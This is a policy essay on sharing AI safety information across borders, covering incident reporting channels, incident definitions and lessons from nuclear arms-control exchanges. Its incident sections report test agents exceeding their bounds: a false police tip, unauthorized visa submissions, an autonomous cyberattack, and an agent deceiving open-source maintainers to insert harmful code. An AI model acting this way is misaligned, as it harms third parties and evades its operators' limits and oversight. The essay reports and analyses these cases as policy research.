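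NeurIPS reversed the rule after four days and apologised, saying that a miscommunication with its lawyers had led it to link to a tool covering far more restrictions than it had to follow. The association, which had withdrawn funding for Chinese scientists to attend, still refused to count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when assessing scientists' work. One Chinese researcher who had helped run the conference's reviewing said that many of his peers had decided not to submit papers, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" in China.

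China's response to the four-day American mistake went on for months, and by then it was China's own rule that discouraged Chinese researchers from taking part. Someone could measure how many stayed away by comparing the change in Chinese papers at NeurIPS between 2025 and 2026 with the change at similar conferences that had no such dispute. A drop at NeurIPS alone would be much better evidence than a general decline.

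### Whether departures spread expertise

When a researcher leaves the United States for the institute in Singapore or London, the world gains another place that can test models well, which supporters of shared testing want. Flynn and colleagues found that many Chinese students who avoided American doctorates went to other English-speaking countries. According to BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), continental Europe has more recently gained ground on those countries as a destination for people with doctorates in any field. Earlier research on migration found that universities benefit when foreign scientists arrive.

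The few researchers in the 2019 sample who returned to China have been influential. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are open-weight, so safety researchers anywhere can study them. But US agencies accuse Moonshot and other companies of copying American models. Yang's return spread the ability to build advanced AI, but it is unclear whether it also spread safety expertise.

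Recent migration figures give the argument only modest support. In Stanford HAI's data, Britain's net gain was only 5.2 in 2025, while America's had fallen by almost 300 since 2022. The other 20 countries in the data together lost about as many people as the United States gained, which suggests that America's smaller gain mostly reflects smaller losses elsewhere. BCG likewise found that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19 per cent in a year. Researchers who stay in their own country can still strengthen its institutions, but they may never learn how an American developer tests its models.

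AI safety researchers who move abroad can lose access to the models they study. A red-teamer who moves from San Francisco to London keeps her knowledge of biology and her experience of attacking safeguards, and she may train ten British colleagues. However, the most advanced models remain with American companies, and she loses whatever access her old job gave her. She can help Britain test open-weight models straight away, but she can help test unreleased American models only if the US government and the developers give her access.

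## Exchanging information about AI incidents

A red-teamer who has lost access to a model can still learn from its failures if someone reports them. Localization rules should therefore hinder incident exchange less than they hinder red-teaming, and the known cases from 2026 are consistent with this. In those cases, late detection and companies' reluctance to disclose seem to have hindered exchange more than localization rules did.

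### How a report reaches another country

Suppose a developer in California runs a test in which an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, and an institute in Singapore is planning a similar test. Before the institute can learn from the failure, the developer has to notice it and tell the US government, an American agency has to pass the report to Singapore, and officials there have to understand it.

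Developers often discover incidents late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the police heard in early October. Another test model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it used the real one on the State Department's website. It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, and the department heard in October. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. A foreign government that received them all unsorted would have had trouble finding the few that mattered.

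The victim of an AI incident is sometimes the first to know about it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists users and victims, as well as companies, among those who can report incidents. A victim in Singapore could report an incident to the Singaporean government without US government approval.

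A developer that knows about an incident may still prefer not to report it. Hoefer points out that a candid report can describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing or prosecuting the company. The report may also show competitors how the company's safeguards work. The June export order, which followed one outside report, gave American developers another reason to be cautious.

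Companies can also tell each other about incidents without telling a government. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum under which firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. How the firms use the agreement in practice is unclear.

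Security restrictions mostly apply when one government wants to tell another about an incident. An agency might add intelligence to the developer's report and classify the result, which would limit it to cleared officials in a few friendly countries. Export law could cover particular details, such as an unpublished way to make a toxin, just as it covers deemed exports to foreign colleagues. But an account of how someone set up a test badly rarely contains intelligence or controlled details, and the agency could send that part separately.

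### The British institute's incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at UK AISI flagged data leaving one of its test systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They had been comparing two simulated networks used for hacking tests, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the people who ran it. One of them refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

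The institute published this account in August, at most five weeks after the discovery. It named the two models responsible and admitted several mistakes of its own. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it usually did in such tests. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve within bounds. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and the monitoring was not designed for real-time use.

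An evaluator in Singapore could have used this information the same day to check her own tests for unnecessary internet access and impossible tasks. She would not have needed an export licence or a copy of either model.

The numbers are harder to use. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong (21 per cent), compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). Most of the trouble came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused things that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. The difference between the two rates is therefore weak evidence that Mythos is far more dangerous, and 21 per cent is a poor estimate of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere.

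The institute's public summary does not name the software project, the people the agents targeted or the other five models. Protecting the victims is a good reason for the first two omissions. Before publishing, the institute notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and helped it clean up and warn users. It also contacted other affected parties and was investigating further with Anthropic and OpenAI. The summary does not mention telling any foreign government.

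Foreign institutes could read the summary once it was published, but an institute that ran a similar test in the first days of August might have made the same mistakes. A private warning on 29 July could have been two sentences long and contained nothing sensitive. If the British institute sent one, it has not said so publicly.

UK AISI kept publishing after it paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, describes what the institute changed before resuming most of its work. On 23 October, UK AISI added an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

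Localization matters more for checking the British account. The institute could not tell when the agent realised it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. A second team could investigate this, but only by using Mythos 5 with its filters off, and a team in Singapore would probably have needed White House approval to do so.

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames that summer's failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments. He thinks cybersecurity standards that were already several years old would have prevented the failures. The British institute partly accepts this explanation for its own case, but found that agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. If Thallam's explanation is sufficient, other institutes mainly need better network controls.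 Otherwise, they also need to know which models are prone to this behavior, which requires access.

Even a prompt public warning may not prevent another incident. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems nine days before the British agents began to misbehave. The institute later wrote that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

### Three definitions of an incident

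Governments that want to exchange reports also have to agree on what to report. The British case would count differently under three current definitions.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The British case meets this definition, which doesn't require anyone outside the organization to be affected.

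The OECD, by contrast, calls an event an AI incident only if it leads to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Since the British institute found no harm, its case was a hazard. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by results such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. On the published facts, the British case probably doesn't qualify. An American official who looked for similar events in a European list of serious incidents might wrongly conclude that none had occurred.

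The US government has not settled on one scope either. The guidance does not treat an agent's action as a control incident if an attacker caused it, while the White House's new AI task force also wants to hear about jailbreaks and hacks. The guidance leaves a severity scale for future work. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed sharing incident information as something still to work on.

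### The channels that exist

The strongest American demand came on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The leaders of the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. They called this "not optional", but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the leaders did not specify a penalty. The leaders wanted Anthropic to be open with the public and the organisations involved, but did not mention foreign governments.

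Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, is to build the system that companies will use for these reports. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. For now, AI companies' duty to report seems to rest on official pressure and on an accord with them that President Trump has called "morally binding".

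The US clearinghouse of July 2026, created under Trump's June executive order, lets AI companies and agencies such as the Treasury and the Pentagon exchange information about possible vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The law firm DWT (2026) says the order sets up a voluntary partnership between the federal government, developers and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix software flaws. A report of an agent deceiving people during a test would not obviously belong in the clearinghouse. Foreign governments are not among the partners, though their citizens benefit whenever a software company publishes a fix.

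The EU has the clearest legal duty to report AI incidents. Under the AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act also allows, but does not require, the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators with whom they have a confidentiality arrangement. As of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Papernotes' summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

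The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, gives governments 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, but no one is required to complete a report or share it. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, reports that participants in its 2025 annual AI governance meeting built on the OECD's work in closed sessions on the institutions needed to prepare for serious incidents.

Only the partnership between Britain and Canada names a foreign government as the recipient. Their October 2026 agreement provides for "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office. The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These channels are well suited to secrets, but six of the ten members of the International Network, including Singapore and Japan, are outside the alliance. The announcement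 sets no deadline and does not appear to create a legal duty. Britain also has no mandatory reporting, so it can share only what it happens to learn.

| Channel | Is it binding? | Do foreign governments receive anything? |
|---|---|---|
| US task force requirement | Officials say so, but no stated penalty | Nothing promised beyond what becomes public |
| US clearinghouse | No | No reports, though published repairs help everyone |
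| EU serious-incident reporting | Yes | Member states do; others may, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| OECD common framework | No | A shared format, but no guaranteed reports |
| UK–Canada partnership | No evident legal duty | Yes, the two partners |

A binding American rule on reporting AI incidents could take years, judging by cybersecurity. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and the planned rule would give them 72 hours to do so. In July 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) reported that the rule was expected within months. In November, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still awaiting White House review. The delayed rule concerns reports to the US government, and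 sharing them with other countries would be a further step.

### How aviation does it

In aviation, countries exchange detailed reports about failures while protecting some of the evidence. Under an international convention, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each may send a representative. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators publish their findings, but the rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements.

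If AI had similar rules, Britain would have had to notify the US government in July, because American companies built both models. An American representative could have joined the investigation and seen the full logs, while everyone else received the published findings. Investigators would not have needed to reveal the models' weights, just as a crash report does not contain everything needed to build the aircraft.

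The main difference from aviation is that an air crash is hard to miss, while an AI agent's false tip can sit unnoticed in a company's logs for two months. A system for exchanging information about AI incidents would therefore depend much more on monitoring. Aircraft makers also need foreign regulators' approval to sell abroad, which gives those regulators some power to demand answers. Few governments have that power over AI developers.

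### Weighing the obstacles

None of the delays that companies and governments have disclosed was clearly due to a localization rule. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic learned of the tip after about two months, and the police were told perhaps two weeks later. The British institute published its mistakes for anyone to read. OpenAI has also published several incidents, along with its own framework for reporting them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

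However, this evidence is biased because it includes only public incidents. If an agency had classified a report and withheld it from allies, outsiders would not know. Localization may also matter more once the Pentagon official's system is running. Companies that now publish their failures might decide that reporting them to the US government is enough, and other governments would then learn less than they do today.

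To find out which obstacle matters most, governments could record five dates for every serious incident: when it happened, and when the developer, the developer's government, a foreign government and the public each learned of it. They could also record what each sender removed from its report and why. If most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident, as in Philadelphia, better monitoring would help more than any agreement between governments. If reports regularly reached one government but were not passed on to others, classification and export law would be the more likely causes.

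The Network's members could also run a reporting drill, as the US guidance already advises developers to do. They could send two invented reports through their usual channels, one about a badly configured test and one with details that export law might cover, and time both. If the report about the badly configured test also took weeks, something other than export law would have to be delaying it, such as the lack of a common form or of anyone responsible for passing reports on.

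Another comparison is between incidents involving open-weight models and those involving closed models. Governments have little reason to keep reports of open-weight models' failures within their borders, so if these reports reached other countries no faster than reports about closed models, localization would probably not be the main obstacle to sharing incident information.

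## What arms-control science shows about cooperating under secrecy

Rival governments guard technical information about nuclear weapons more closely than any AI incident report, yet they have exchanged some of it. Since the 1980s, American scientists have measured a Soviet nuclear test at the test site, helped Chinese colleagues protect nuclear material from theft, and told Russian engineers which safety designs were not worth pursuing. These exchanges show that scientists can work together without giving away the secrets they most need to keep. But the work often produced less science than its reputation suggests, and political events usually determined when it ended.

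### Listening to nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The treaty did not take effect for 16 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, successive American presidents maintained that the United States could not tell for certain from a distance whether a Soviet test had broken the limit.

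Part of the difficulty was that explosions of the same size produce different seismic magnitudes in different rock. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield (the energy it releases) from the waves it sends through the ground, using the approximate formula *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀*Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, *b* is about 0.75, and *a* depends on the local rock. If American analysts used a value of *a* that was 0.2 too low, they would estimate a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 277 kilotons. To get *a* right, they needed instruments near the test site or an explosion of known yield there.

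In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site, according to the group's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). By July the group had about a dozen instruments in Kazakhstan, which the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. The permanent stations were to have seismometers at the bottom of 300-foot boreholes, able to detect explosions of a few tons. The first year would cost the group an estimated $2.4 million.

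The stations recorded how the ground shook, so the Americans learned about Soviet geology without going near a weapon. The main obstacle came from the Reagan administration, which would let Soviet seismologists see the proposed American station sites only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American system for measuring yields. The Soviet side did not accept, so its scientists could enter the United States but not visit the sites. The restriction would not have stopped the measurements, because the group still planned to build the stations and send the data by microwave link to a laboratory in San Diego.

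In their Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with restarting stalled negotiations and showing that American accusations of Soviet violations were mistaken. The group was hardly neutral, since it wanted to prove that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

The two governments then ran an official experiment. On 17 August 1988 in Nevada and 14 September at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, each set off a nuclear device while teams from both countries measured the yield. One method, CORRTEX, uses a cable buried near the device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens shows how big the explosion is. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* explains that each team brought its own equipment, so the experiment could compare the methods directly.

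Even while Soviet scientists were in Nevada preparing for the August test, the Americans exploded two other devices and kept the exact size of each classified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*. Scientists could also avoid the problem by using something that wasn't secret. That April, they set off 10 tons of TNT under a Nevada desert for a verification experiment, according to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*.

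The comparison helped the governments agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty, which came into force in 1990. In a 1988 statement held by the Reagan Library, the White House said the tests had shown that CORRTEX, "our preferred method", was effective and not intrusive, which it had already argued before the tests. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than any of the methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Ordinary joint research followed. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, two seismologists from Moscow and one from New York, studied the area around the Soviet site in *A Study of Small Explosions and Earthquakes During 1961-1989*.

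### Protecting nuclear material in China

In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, Prindle (1998) traces the American exchanges with Chinese nuclear scientists to a State Department request of July 1994. She managed the China programmes at Sandia, one of three American weapons laboratories that took part. Much of the work was about protecting stored nuclear material from theft. In Beijing, the scientists held workshops and built a model storage site at a civilian institute. They also wrote a glossary. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, locks and a barcode system for the site, and the Chinese supplied the building, fences and radiation detectors.

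American and Chinese officials approved every topic in advance. The Americans checked visitors' backgrounds, decided which parts of their laboratories the visitors could enter, and coached their own scientists on handling sensitive questions. The choice of subject also protected secrets. The Americans taught their Chinese colleagues how to work out where cameras and gauges should go, and the Chinese could then do this at their real storage sites without showing the sites to anyone.

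In 1996 Sandia proposed a joint seismic experiment, but the institute thought to run China's main test site refused because it feared the Americans could use the experiment to work out the size of past Chinese tests. Foreign seismic stations had already recorded *m* for those tests, so an experiment that supplied *a* would have let the Americans calculate *Y* for all of them with the yield formula. The Soviet Union had accepted a similar risk ten years earlier, presumably because accurate yields would help clear it of cheating.

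In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox alleged that such exchanges had helped China steal nuclear weapon designs. Academic reviewers have since found many of the committee's claims unsupported or wrong. Prosecutors brought 59 charges against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and dropped all but one after he had been held for nine months. The exchanges ended anyway. They had improved Chinese methods somewhat, on a budget equivalent to about two full-time staff. Their precautions satisfied the scientists but did not protect the programme from a public accusation.

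Contact later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, writes that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. NTI still brought experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

### Sharing an idea without the design

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without authorisation from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, its main rival, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. Explaining the basic idea revealed little. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, said that even a 12-year-old who had been told the concept would soon understand how such a lock works. But details of how a lock connects to a particular warhead are much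 more sensitive, because they may reveal how the weapon works.

American and Russian scientists found a way around this in a separate exchange on warhead security between 1994 and 2005. The Russians were building a system to monitor the location and condition of their warheads. Without describing what they had done, the Americans could tell the Russians that an approach would fail. Such hints are useful only to someone who already knows the subject, and participants said it helped that they had worked together before. The exchange ended as relations worsened and costs rose.

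China asked for help with an older type of lock in the early 1990s and did not get it. American officials were reportedly unsure how to explain locks without revealing too much about their own weapons, and helping the Chinese military was politically risky after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The two sides also lacked a common vocabulary. Sandia's chief scientist said that Chinese scientists had confused the locks with a different technique. RAND recounts that American policymakers feared better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

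An American AI developer could give similar hints, for example by warning a Chinese developer that a certain safeguard stops working in long conversations, without saying what it uses instead. The warning would still give away useful information, because knowing which approaches fail can save AI researchers a good deal of time and computing power.

### Norwegian inspectors and a British warhead

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to study how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, like Norway, could confirm that a country with them, like Britain, had dismantled a warhead. They worked together even though the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway make a nuclear weapon and bars Norway from accepting such help.

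Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes their main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The two countries swapped roles, with Britons playing the inspectors and Norwegians playing the owners of a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The hosts took away phones and watches, searched the inspectors with metal detectors, covered sensitive objects, and collected all notes at the exit. Host staff took most of the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors sealed containers with glitter set in glue, which formed a pattern nobody could copy, and compared photographs of the seals to check whether anyone had opened the containers.

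The precautions were imperfect. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts, and some could take measurements unsupervised. Both teams were still highly confident that they had met their obligations, although none of the checks could confirm that the object was a bomb of the declared type.

A more realistic exercise in Britain in December 2010, this time with Norwegians as the inspectors, shows how secrecy can hinder inspections. The hosts would not hand over building plans or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't tell how someone might smuggle material out or whether the hosts could fool their radiation detector. They left without a suitable plan for an inspection.

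Plant (2019) judges in *The Disarmament Laboratory* that the early years produced more mutual understanding than technical progress. Over the same period, Britain secretly did far more with the United States. A 1958 defence agreement allows the two countries to exchange classified nuclear information, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) says this let them investigate highly sensitive questions in depth. In 2011 they dismantled a realistic mock-up containing real fissile material in a working British weapons plant. Even in this exercise, participants' confidence in the process could easily be disrupted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

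The Americans benefited too, because they could measure a type of British warhead they did not own. But few outsiders could learn from this work, which began in 2000 and which the governments did not acknowledge until President Obama's second term. The Norwegian project, by contrast, published its designs, software and test data for anyone to use. The British also said that the Norwegians had brought a fresh perspective that challenged long-held opinions. This is some evidence that foreign testers notice what domestic ones miss, though it comes from a joint diplomatic paper.

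### How an information barrier works

The best-known product of the Norwegian project is an information barrier, a device that lets an inspector confirm a fact about a secret object without seeing the measurement. It works as follows:

1. The host declares that a sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium, which is mostly the isotope plutonium-239 with a little plutonium-240.
2. The two sides agree in advance on the lowest ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 that will count.
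3. A detector next to the container records the energies of the gamma rays that come out. Each isotope has its own pattern.
4. A computer in a closed unit calculates the ratio from these energies and compares it with the agreed threshold.
5. The unit shows a green light if the ratio is high enough and a red one if it isn't.
6. The unit deletes the measurements.

The inspector learns that the plutonium is weapons-grade but not its exact composition, which the host may want to hide. She must be sure that the host hasn't rigged the light to always turn green, and the host must be sure that the unit isn't secretly storing data. Norway and Britain therefore designed the unit together, using ordinary commercial parts that inspectors could take away and check.

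Even a single light can reveal a secret if the inspector may ask too many questions. Suppose she knows that the ratio is between 10 and 20 and can choose a new threshold each time. She starts at 15, and the light rules out half the range. If she keeps halving the range, she knows the ratio to within 0.1 after seven questions. The two sides therefore have to fix the threshold before the inspection and keep to it.

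The barrier also can't show that the object is a warhead, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium would turn the light green too. Researchers call this the initialization problem. Norway and the United Kingdom had not solved it when they published *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), which stresses that the device was a research tool and not ready for real inspections. American and Russian scientists demonstrated another barrier at Los Alamos in 2000, but no treaty inspection ever used it.

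### A barrier for an AI model

Suppose an American developer tells the British institute that its unreleased model gives dangerous answers to fewer than 2 per cent of a set of questions about biological weapons. The developer wants to keep the model secret, and the institute wants to keep the questions secret, partly because the developer could otherwise train the model to pass. An arrangement like the warhead barrier would have to protect both secrets.

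| What both sides need | For a warhead | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed question | Is the isotope ratio above the threshold? | Are fewer than 2 per cent of the answers dangerous? |
| Equipment neither side can rig | Joint design, with two versions of the software to see which was easier to check | Test software and a computer that both sides have inspected, with no internet connection |
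| A trial on known objects | Plutonium samples of known composition | Open-weight models, some safe and some deliberately made unsafe |
| Proof that it is the right object | Seals and documents, but no full solution | A digital fingerprint of the weights |
| No leftover data | Automatic deletion | Deletion of the questions, the answers and the copied model |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the weights changes the code. The institute could record the code during the test and later check that the developer was offering customers the same model, if somebody could inspect the developer's servers. The institute would also have to check the filters and instructions around the model, since these affect the answers. Identifying a model is easier than identifying a warhead, but it still requires access that no developer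 has to give.

Marking is harder because a radiation detector measures energies, whereas someone or something has to judge whether an answer is dangerous. If British staff read the answers, the barrier no longer hides them, so another AI model would have to mark them inside the closed computer. Suppose the developer's model gives ten dangerous answers to 1,000 questions, which is within the promised 2 per cent. If the marking model also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless answers, it adds about 50 false alarms, and the light turns red even though the developer's model is within the limit. In the International Network's 2025 exercise, the marking models' judgements differed from people's in about a quarter of cases.

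Repeated attempts are a problem here too. If an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer may run the test 20 times and report the best result, the model has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. Both sides would have to agree on the number of runs and count the failures.

An information barrier would suit evaluation science when the question is already clear, but it would be nearly useless for red-teaming. A red-teamer reads each answer, guesses why an attack failed and tries another, and in 2025 Anthropic gave its government testers extra information to help them do this. A barrier would withhold that information. It would also hide why results disagree. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama in 2024, their first mathematics scores were 96.4, 94.8 and 89.9. If a barrier had shown them only a green light for a pass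 and a red light for a fail, with a pass mark of 93, Singapore would have seen red and the others green. They could not have compared logs to find out that the software caused the difference.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Arms-control scientists dealt with a limited number of physical objects. A warhead can be in only one place, so inspectors can follow it through a plant with seals and cameras. But a developer can easily copy an AI model, and inspectors who watch one copy learn nothing about the others. Nuclear verification methods could help confirm what a particular model does, but they would not show that a company had deleted a dangerous model or had no secret one.

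Governments also owned the weapons and employed many of the scientists, so two governments could agree on the terms of a visit themselves. A joint test of an unreleased AI model also needs the consent of a private company, which has to consider its customers and competitors. In September 2026, the White House could keep British testers away from American models, but the British government could not order the developers to let them in.

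The difference in speed may weaken the comparison with arms control the most. Britain and Norway spent eight years on an information barrier that was still a research tool at the end. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and at that pace a developer would release about 35 models in eight years. A closed test computer could be reused for each new model, so the delay need not recur, but the test questions would go out of date much faster than a test for plutonium does. AI evaluators also still disagree about how to measure a dangerous ability, whereas nobody disputed what a kiloton was.

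Some of this work is easier for AI researchers than for arms-control scientists. In their 2009 exercise, Britain and Norway used cobalt instead of real weapon material because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade them to share weapon secrets. AI institutes can practise on real open-weight models that are only months behind the best. They can also send test software to every partner in seconds, whereas the Americans had to take their CORRTEX equipment to Kazakhstan.

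The difference between Britain's work with Norway and its work with the United States also matters for allies. Britain's early access to American models rests only on goodwill. A formal agreement like the one signed in 1958 could specify who may see what, and would be harder to suspend. But it would favour a few close allies over countries such as Kenya and Singapore, and if the results were classified, researchers elsewhere would learn as little as they did from the secret British-American work on warheads.

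### Contacts before a treaty

Supporters of early cooperation can accept most of these differences and reply that it mattered less for the devices than for letting scientists get to know each other and test their methods before their governments needed them. When the politics improved, the scientists were ready. The private seismic project of 1986 was followed by the official experiment of 1988, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part in 1988, considered that experiment the key to all his later work with Americans. RAND draws the same lesson from the locks, finding that earlier contact made cooperation with the Soviet Union possible and that the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

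If this is right, governments should let researchers start before an AI treaty is in prospect, and the speed of AI progress makes waiting riskier. Brookings and Tsinghua's glossary could be useful later even if it has achieved little so far. Such early work also reveals little sensitive information, because it consists mostly of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rated safest to share.

The evidence for this reply is weaker than the sequence of dates suggests. The private seismologists reached Kazakhstan 12 years after the 1974 treaty was signed, so their work preceded only its ratification. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was also improving relations with the United States, and his policy may have caused both the scientific contact and the ratification. Early contact also often led to no treaty. Britain and Norway began their project in 2007, but Plant points out that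 by 2019 the only nuclear arms-control agreement Britain had joined was the ban on test explosions, which it had signed before the project began.

Governments may also pursue joint science for reasons that have little to do with its results. In 2007 more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against their government's plan to keep Britain's nuclear weapons. Plant thinks research on verifying disarmament helped ministers answer such critics, though he doubts this was their whole motive. An AI dialogue could similarly let two governments look responsible without accepting any limits.

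### The cases that left no record

People tend to study the exchanges that someone remembers fondly. Much of the evidence on these four cases comes from participants, including an advocacy group describing its own project and two governments reporting on their joint work. Exchanges that officials refused to approve, or that failed quietly, leave few records. In about 2014, British weapons scientists held a technical meeting on verification with their Chinese counterparts at Mianyang, in south-western China. Plant found almost no public information about the meeting except its location, and assumed that no others had followed. A history of successful exchanges would omit this meeting, yet it may be more typical of contact between rivals than the 1988 experiment.

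The bias can also hide harm, because a government that lost a secret through an exchange would have good reason not to announce it, and the government that gained the secret would have even more. The Cox committee's failure to prove its case shows that some accusations were false, but secrets may still have leaked.

Historians could reduce the bias by starting from proposals instead of results. The officials who oversaw the American exchanges with China had to approve each topic, so their files should show both what they refused and what they allowed. A researcher could follow every proposal from 1994 to 1998 and count how many led to a meeting, a published method, a change at a real storage site or a confirmed leak. The AI institutes could make a similar study of their own work much easier by keeping a list of proposals now, including the joint tests that a government or a developer turned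 down.
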